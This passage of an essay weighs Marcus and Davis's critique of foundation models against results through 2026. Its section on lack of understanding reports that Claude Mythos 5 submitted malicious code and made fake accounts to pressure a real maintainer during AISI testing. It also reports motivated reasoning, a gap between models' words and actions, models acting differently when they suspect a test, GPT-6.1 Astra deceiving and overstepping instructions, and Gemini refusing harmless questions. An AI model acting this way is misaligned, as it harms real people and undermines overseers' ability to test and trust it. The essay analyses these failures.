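Freelance work is often less well defined. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the written brief and accompanying files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

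By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to the results published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, so contamination is unlikely to explain the rise.

GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on the same index, although it had solved 98% of the physics problems. This is probably partly because a brief for an animation leaves a lot to taste, and an agent can't test whether a client will like the result as it can test a formula. But the projects also require different skills, including work with audio, video and three-dimensional models. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap comes from the open-ended briefs and how much from a lack of practice with such files.

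A client who relied on Fable 5.2 alone would still be disappointed more than half the time, which makes it far less reliable than an operating system. But comparison with a freelancer's work is a demanding test, since a second freelancer would not always match the first either. Work that falls short of a finished product may also still save somebody time. The score has risen quickly too, so 41.3% may soon be out of date.

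### Questions about suicide

Marcus and Davis's most disturbing example came from 2020, when the health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical adviser. A pretend patient asked whether they should kill themselves, and GPT-3 replied that it thought they should.

Ryan McBain and colleagues tested newer chatbots in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). They wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. Then they put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question in the most dangerous category, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, such as requests for statistics. For questions between those extremes, the chatbots' responses did not match the clinicians' ratings well. ChatGPT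 and Claude directly answered most of the questions rated one level below the most dangerous, while Gemini often declined even harmless ones. Refusing a harmless question is also a problem, since the person asking may be looking for help.

McBain and colleagues asked single questions, but people in distress often talk to a chatbot for weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. But it also estimated that in a given week 0.15% of its hundreds of millions of users had conversations with explicit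 signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small failure rate would affect many people.

Several families have sued AI companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Lawsuits don't show how common such failures are, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. But OpenAI's defence is compatible with the parents' complaint, because a chatbot could give the right advice 100 times and still do harm on another occasion. This is the kind of unreliability that Marcus and Davis had in mind.

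### Surgery and law

Researchers have since measured some progress in surgery and law, where Marcus and Davis had found the Stanford report's forecasts unexplained.

In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues used recorded demonstrations to train a robot to clip and cut a duct and an artery, which is part of a gallbladder removal. One network monitors the operation and generates instructions in plain language, and another turns them into movements. The robot completed these steps without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. It could also recover from some of its own mistakes, which matters more in a long procedure than getting each step right the first time.

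However, the gallbladders had been removed from the animals, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing. Eight operations is also a small sample, since a robot that failed one in five would still have about a one-in-six chance of completing eight in a row. The experiment supplies some of the explanation that Marcus and Davis found missing from the Stanford report, but it comes nowhere near showing that a robot is safe to use on a person.

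Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), gave law students six realistic legal tasks and randomly assigned them to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or with neither. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks. The productivity gains with o1-preview ranged from 34% to 140%. But o1-preview also introduced some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on documents from a legal database, contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

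Invented citations have reached the courts as well. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred court decisions about such fabrications. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so the catalogue doesn't give an error rate. Looking up whether a case exists is also easy, and these lawyers hadn't done it. Their experience is stronger evidence against trusting a model's output unchecked, which Marcus and Davis warned about, than against using a model at all.

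### Does lack of understanding explain the failures?

Marcus and Davis attributed such failures to a lack of understanding. That explanation fits GPT-3's suicide answer reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for some of the worst behaviour of 2026, in which models did things they could correctly describe as harmful.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.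 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so it may have misunderstood its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the episode in a simulation and adding more and more information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they did so, the model became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked just as often as before, and did so in every run even with all 16 additions in place.

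Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. The result depended partly on what the models were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed clear evidence of a gap between what they said and what they did.

Marcus and Davis could reply that knowledge a system fails to use is not understanding. They had asked for reusable knowledge, and the models in the car wash study also failed to apply what they knew. This reply has some merit, since Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It took a file meant for AI coding assistants, for example, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

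But the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that simply reasoned badly should also have made some for the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test that explanation, which would require details of how Anthropic trained the model. In a review of other security incidents involving its models, Anthropic identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Better understanding might reduce the biased reasoning, but it's hard to see why it would cure the recklessness.

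The seventh element on Marcus and Davis's list is ambiguous. It asks for reasoning about human values, which is an ability, but their example, not recommending suicide, is a behaviour. Mythos 5 had at least some of the ability, because it could say who would be harmed and that the attack was out of bounds, but it did not act on that judgement. A model can therefore meet much of the seventh requirement as written and still be untrustworthy. A more capable model can also do more damage, because GPT-3 could only give terrible advice, while Mythos 5 could take actions itself.

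New models do not always behave better than earlier ones. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jain also said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

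In that case the tests caught the problem before release, but a good result would have been harder to interpret. In Järviniemi and colleagues' comparison, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 showed the gap between words and actions. The researchers suspect that Opus 5.5 was an exception partly because it more often recognized that it might be under test.

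## Did the models succeed on their own or with help from other methods?

The agents in those tests could use the web, run code and control other software. GPT-3 could only produce text. In 2021 Marcus and Davis complained that models like it had made little practical difference, were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases. They also doubted that such models alone could match specialized systems such as AlphaGo, the poker program Libratus, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

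The complaint about practical effect is now out of date. By October 2025, more than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus called Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, "impressive and possibly game-changing". But he gave much of the credit to the conventional programming around the language model, and took this as proof of what he had been arguing for 25 years.

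### Converting rupees into kroner

As an example of a basic task, Marcus and Davis gave the question "How much is 1256 Indian rupees in Danish Krone?" They explained that an assistant such as Siri looks up the exchange rate in an online database and multiplies. A current chatbot can do the same through tool use, in which the model calls outside software such as a database or calculator. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, runs these calls, returns the results to the model and controls when the process stops.

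Suppose that one rupee is worth 0.07 kroner. The work then goes like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes a request for the value of a rupee in kroner, in a format that the harness recognizes.
2. The harness sends the request to a currency database and adds the result, 0.07, to the text in front of the model.
3. The model writes a second request, for a calculator to multiply 1,256 by 0.07.
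4. The harness runs the calculator and returns 87.92.
5. The model writes that 1,256 rupees are worth 87.92 kroner. The harness finds no further request and shows the user the answer.

The model doesn't need to store the exchange rate or do the arithmetic, but it does need to request the right rate and the right calculation. If it requested the number of rupees in a krone (about 14.29) and multiplied by that, the calculator would multiply correctly, but the answer would be wrong, at nearly 18,000 kroner.

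Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 couldn't query a database, but the obstacle was smaller than they suggested. A model that writes text can write a query, and programmers already knew how to run one. In March 2023, eighteen months after the essay, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 would support plug-ins for this purpose.

Davis tested two of these plug-ins that summer with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) used 105 original problems in science and mathematics. Wolfram Alpha did calculations and looked up scientific data for GPT-4, while Code Interpreter let it write and run programs. GPT-4 got 47 problems fully right with Wolfram Alpha and 53 with Code Interpreter. They concluded that the plug-ins helped a great deal but that GPT-4 was "far from reliable" even with them.

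Many of the errors arose in the interaction between GPT-4 and the Wolfram Alpha plug-in. GPT-4 often failed to put a problem into a form the plug-in could handle, or did a calculation itself that the plug-in would have done more accurately. In one case it tried to estimate a tiny probability by running random simulations, which is a poor method for such rare events.

Other errors had nothing to do with calculation, so access to a calculator couldn't correct them. In one question, Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. With either plug-in, GPT-4 answered that this could not be true, although Lake Michigan is more than big enough.

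### What counts as "on their own"?

Davis gave the same problems to OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model had launched without web browsing or file uploads, according to Digital Scholarship's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, and it had no plug-ins either. Davis (2024) reported in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* that it got 90 of the 105 right. He acknowledges that contamination may have helped, since the problems and answers had been online for over a year. But o1-preview did far better without tools than an older model had done with them.

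Whether o1-preview did this "on its own" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. The strictest reading allows only a pretrained network and a prompt. A looser reading also allows further training, for example to reason through problems, if the network then works without outside software. The loosest reading counts the whole system, including its tools and harness.

If only pretraining counts, Marcus and Davis's doubts have held up fairly well. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI's *o1 system card* explains that, after pretraining, further training taught the o1 models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. GPT-4o also had some training after pretraining, to make it a usable chatbot,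 so even the 12% doesn't measure pretraining alone.

However, it would be odd to disqualify a model for having had further training, since Marcus and Davis included adaptation in what they meant by a foundation model. The fairest reading of "on their own" probably allows further training but not tools.

On that reading, games were still a weakness in 2025. That August the data science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, which had to play without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final, partly because Grok repeatedly gave away pieces. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence of how well the best of them could play now. If tools are allowed, a model that can run software can use Stockfish, a free program that plays better than any human, so winning would show little about the model's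 own chess ability.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics provided stronger evidence for the models. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its system had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. That score was the cutoff for a gold medal. Both systems got full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth.

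In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model had the same time limit as the contestants, used "no tools or internet", and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison also notes that DeepMind's result came from a single model within the time limit. The evidence for DeepMind's score is better because, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google officially entered the competition and had its results certified, whereas OpenAI hired its own judges.

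In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called the performance "awfully impressive" but complained that neither company had explained how its system worked. OpenAI described its system as a language model that used new general-purpose techniques. Davis and Marcus were doubtful. They said its proofs read like the mutterings of an inexperienced lecturer, while other language models wrote much more smoothly, and they thought this suggested that it was "not simply a standard LLM".

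DeepMind, which disclosed a little more, said it had trained its model further on theorem-proving and other problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. A network that uses no tools in the exam may therefore have had a lot of specialized help beforehand. Still, if Wei's account is accurate, a neural network without tools did mathematics far harder than the arithmetic that GPT-3 had failed at.

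Davis and Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI "world-class mathematicians" would exist within a year. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra that had been open for almost 90 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that experts considered it a milestone. A single counterexample doesn't show that an AI is a world-class mathematician, and this one came after Schmidt's one-year deadline. But after the results of that autumn, his prediction looked much better than their dismissal of it.

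### Is Claude Code a vindication?

Marcus's article about Claude Code followed a leak of its source code. He singled out a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points ("if this, then do that"), nested up to 12 levels deep. He compared this to classical symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols, and concluded that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with rules, logic or programs. He attributed its success to this combination rather than to scaling. He called it a "massive vindication" for himself and for others who had defended the approach when prominent researchers disparaged it.

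One problem with this argument is that almost all software, including web browsers, consists of rules for what to do in different cases. Marcus also counts Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic because, he argues, a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for part of the work. By that standard, the rupee converter is neurosymbolic too, and perhaps so is AI Dungeon, which put a conventional game program around GPT-3 in 2020. If the label covers all of these, it applies to Claude Code but doesn't do much to explain why Claude Code is better than its predecessors.

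Measuring how much the harness contributes would require comparing the same model in different harnesses and different models in the same harness. Marcus does neither. Some evidence suggests that a model's surroundings can matter a lot. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 13 points in an independent test, yet Davis and Marcus reported that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got it to solve five of the six by leading it through a series of steps, though they had to include hints for two problems. But better models matter too, as o1-preview's success without plug-ins shows. Marcus therefore has little basis for ruling out scaling as a reason for Claude Code's success.

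Marcus has a better case against anyone who thought that scaling up pretraining would be enough. Developers also added tools, harnesses and further training, and Marcus and Davis had ended their 2021 essay with a call to integrate machine learning with reasoning and knowledge. But the Stanford authors had expected such combinations too, so Claude Code supports their view about as much as it supports Marcus's.

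Andrew Lampinen, who studied mathematical reasoning in people before working on AI, makes a different objection in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026). He accepts that programs and proof checkers are useful to neural networks, but argues that they are external tools and not the source of the intelligence. People use external tools in the same way. Few of us can immediately see the answer to 343 × 822, but we can write the numbers down and see that the first step is to multiply 3 by 2. Each step is easy to recognize, and writing down the results means we don't have to remember them.

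Lampinen traces this idea to connectionism, the tradition in cognitive science that explains thought in terms of neural networks. Leading connectionists described the idea in 1986, before language models began to use calculators, so connectionists did not have to borrow it from their opponents who favored symbolic approaches.

Lampinen also argues from DeepMind's Olympiad results that removing strict symbolic structure improved performance. DeepMind's 2024 system used a language model to guide its search for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It won silver, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and it took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and won gold. This shows that a system can win gold without Lean, but DeepMind also changed much else that year, including the underlying model,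 so it's unclear whether dropping Lean contributed to the improvement.

Marcus and Lampinen are partly arguing about different things. Lampinen wants to know what kind of system thinking is, so it matters that the network controls when the calculator is used, whereas someone converting rupees only needs the calculator to be there. The line between neural and symbolic may not be sharp inside the network either. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that symbolic structures can closely approximate the internal representations of trained networks. If so, training can produce something like symbols without anyone programming them in.

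### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The same dispute arose over a much bigger result in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

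In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that current AI could not have achieved it alone. He stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months. The work had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that a large community had spent years writing in Lean.

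Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports Marcus about the guidance. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he led Claude to the corresponding part of the real problem. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, the argument needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments.

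Marcus said he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof, but the announcement he linked to described some of the ideas behind it as new. Alpöge works for Anthropic and so has a reason to give Claude generous credit, but he also has a fairly strong reason to claim the credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis himself. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later said this figure was a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

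Lean's part in the discovery is harder to assess. A proof checker only tests steps that someone has already proposed. But it can still help with the search, because a model can try many steps, keep those that pass, and build on the many established results in mathlib. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that they used Lean mainly to verify a proof they already had. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean's major role in two rival projects on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one by OpenAI and the other by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster.

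Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he described as brute force applied in a special-purpose way. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for programming and office work. Brute force doesn't seem to explain the Jacobian counterexample either. Lampinen quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The counterexample is short enough to fit in a social media post, so mathematicians did not need millions of lines of Lean to check it.

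Marcus's point about verification is more persuasive. Lean can certify a proof, but no similar program exists for a business plan or a diagnosis. This may be one reason the best agent still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Methods that depend on instant and certain feedback may carry over to such work much more slowly, or not at all.

The Riemann proof also involved more human guidance than many other results of 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. That month Anthropic also published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with three parts, can all be true at once. Most experts had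 believed that any algorithm for it must take exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic said one of its models had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. That answers Marcus's point about human guidance in at least one important case, but a model that works without a mathematician may still use a code interpreter or a proof checker.
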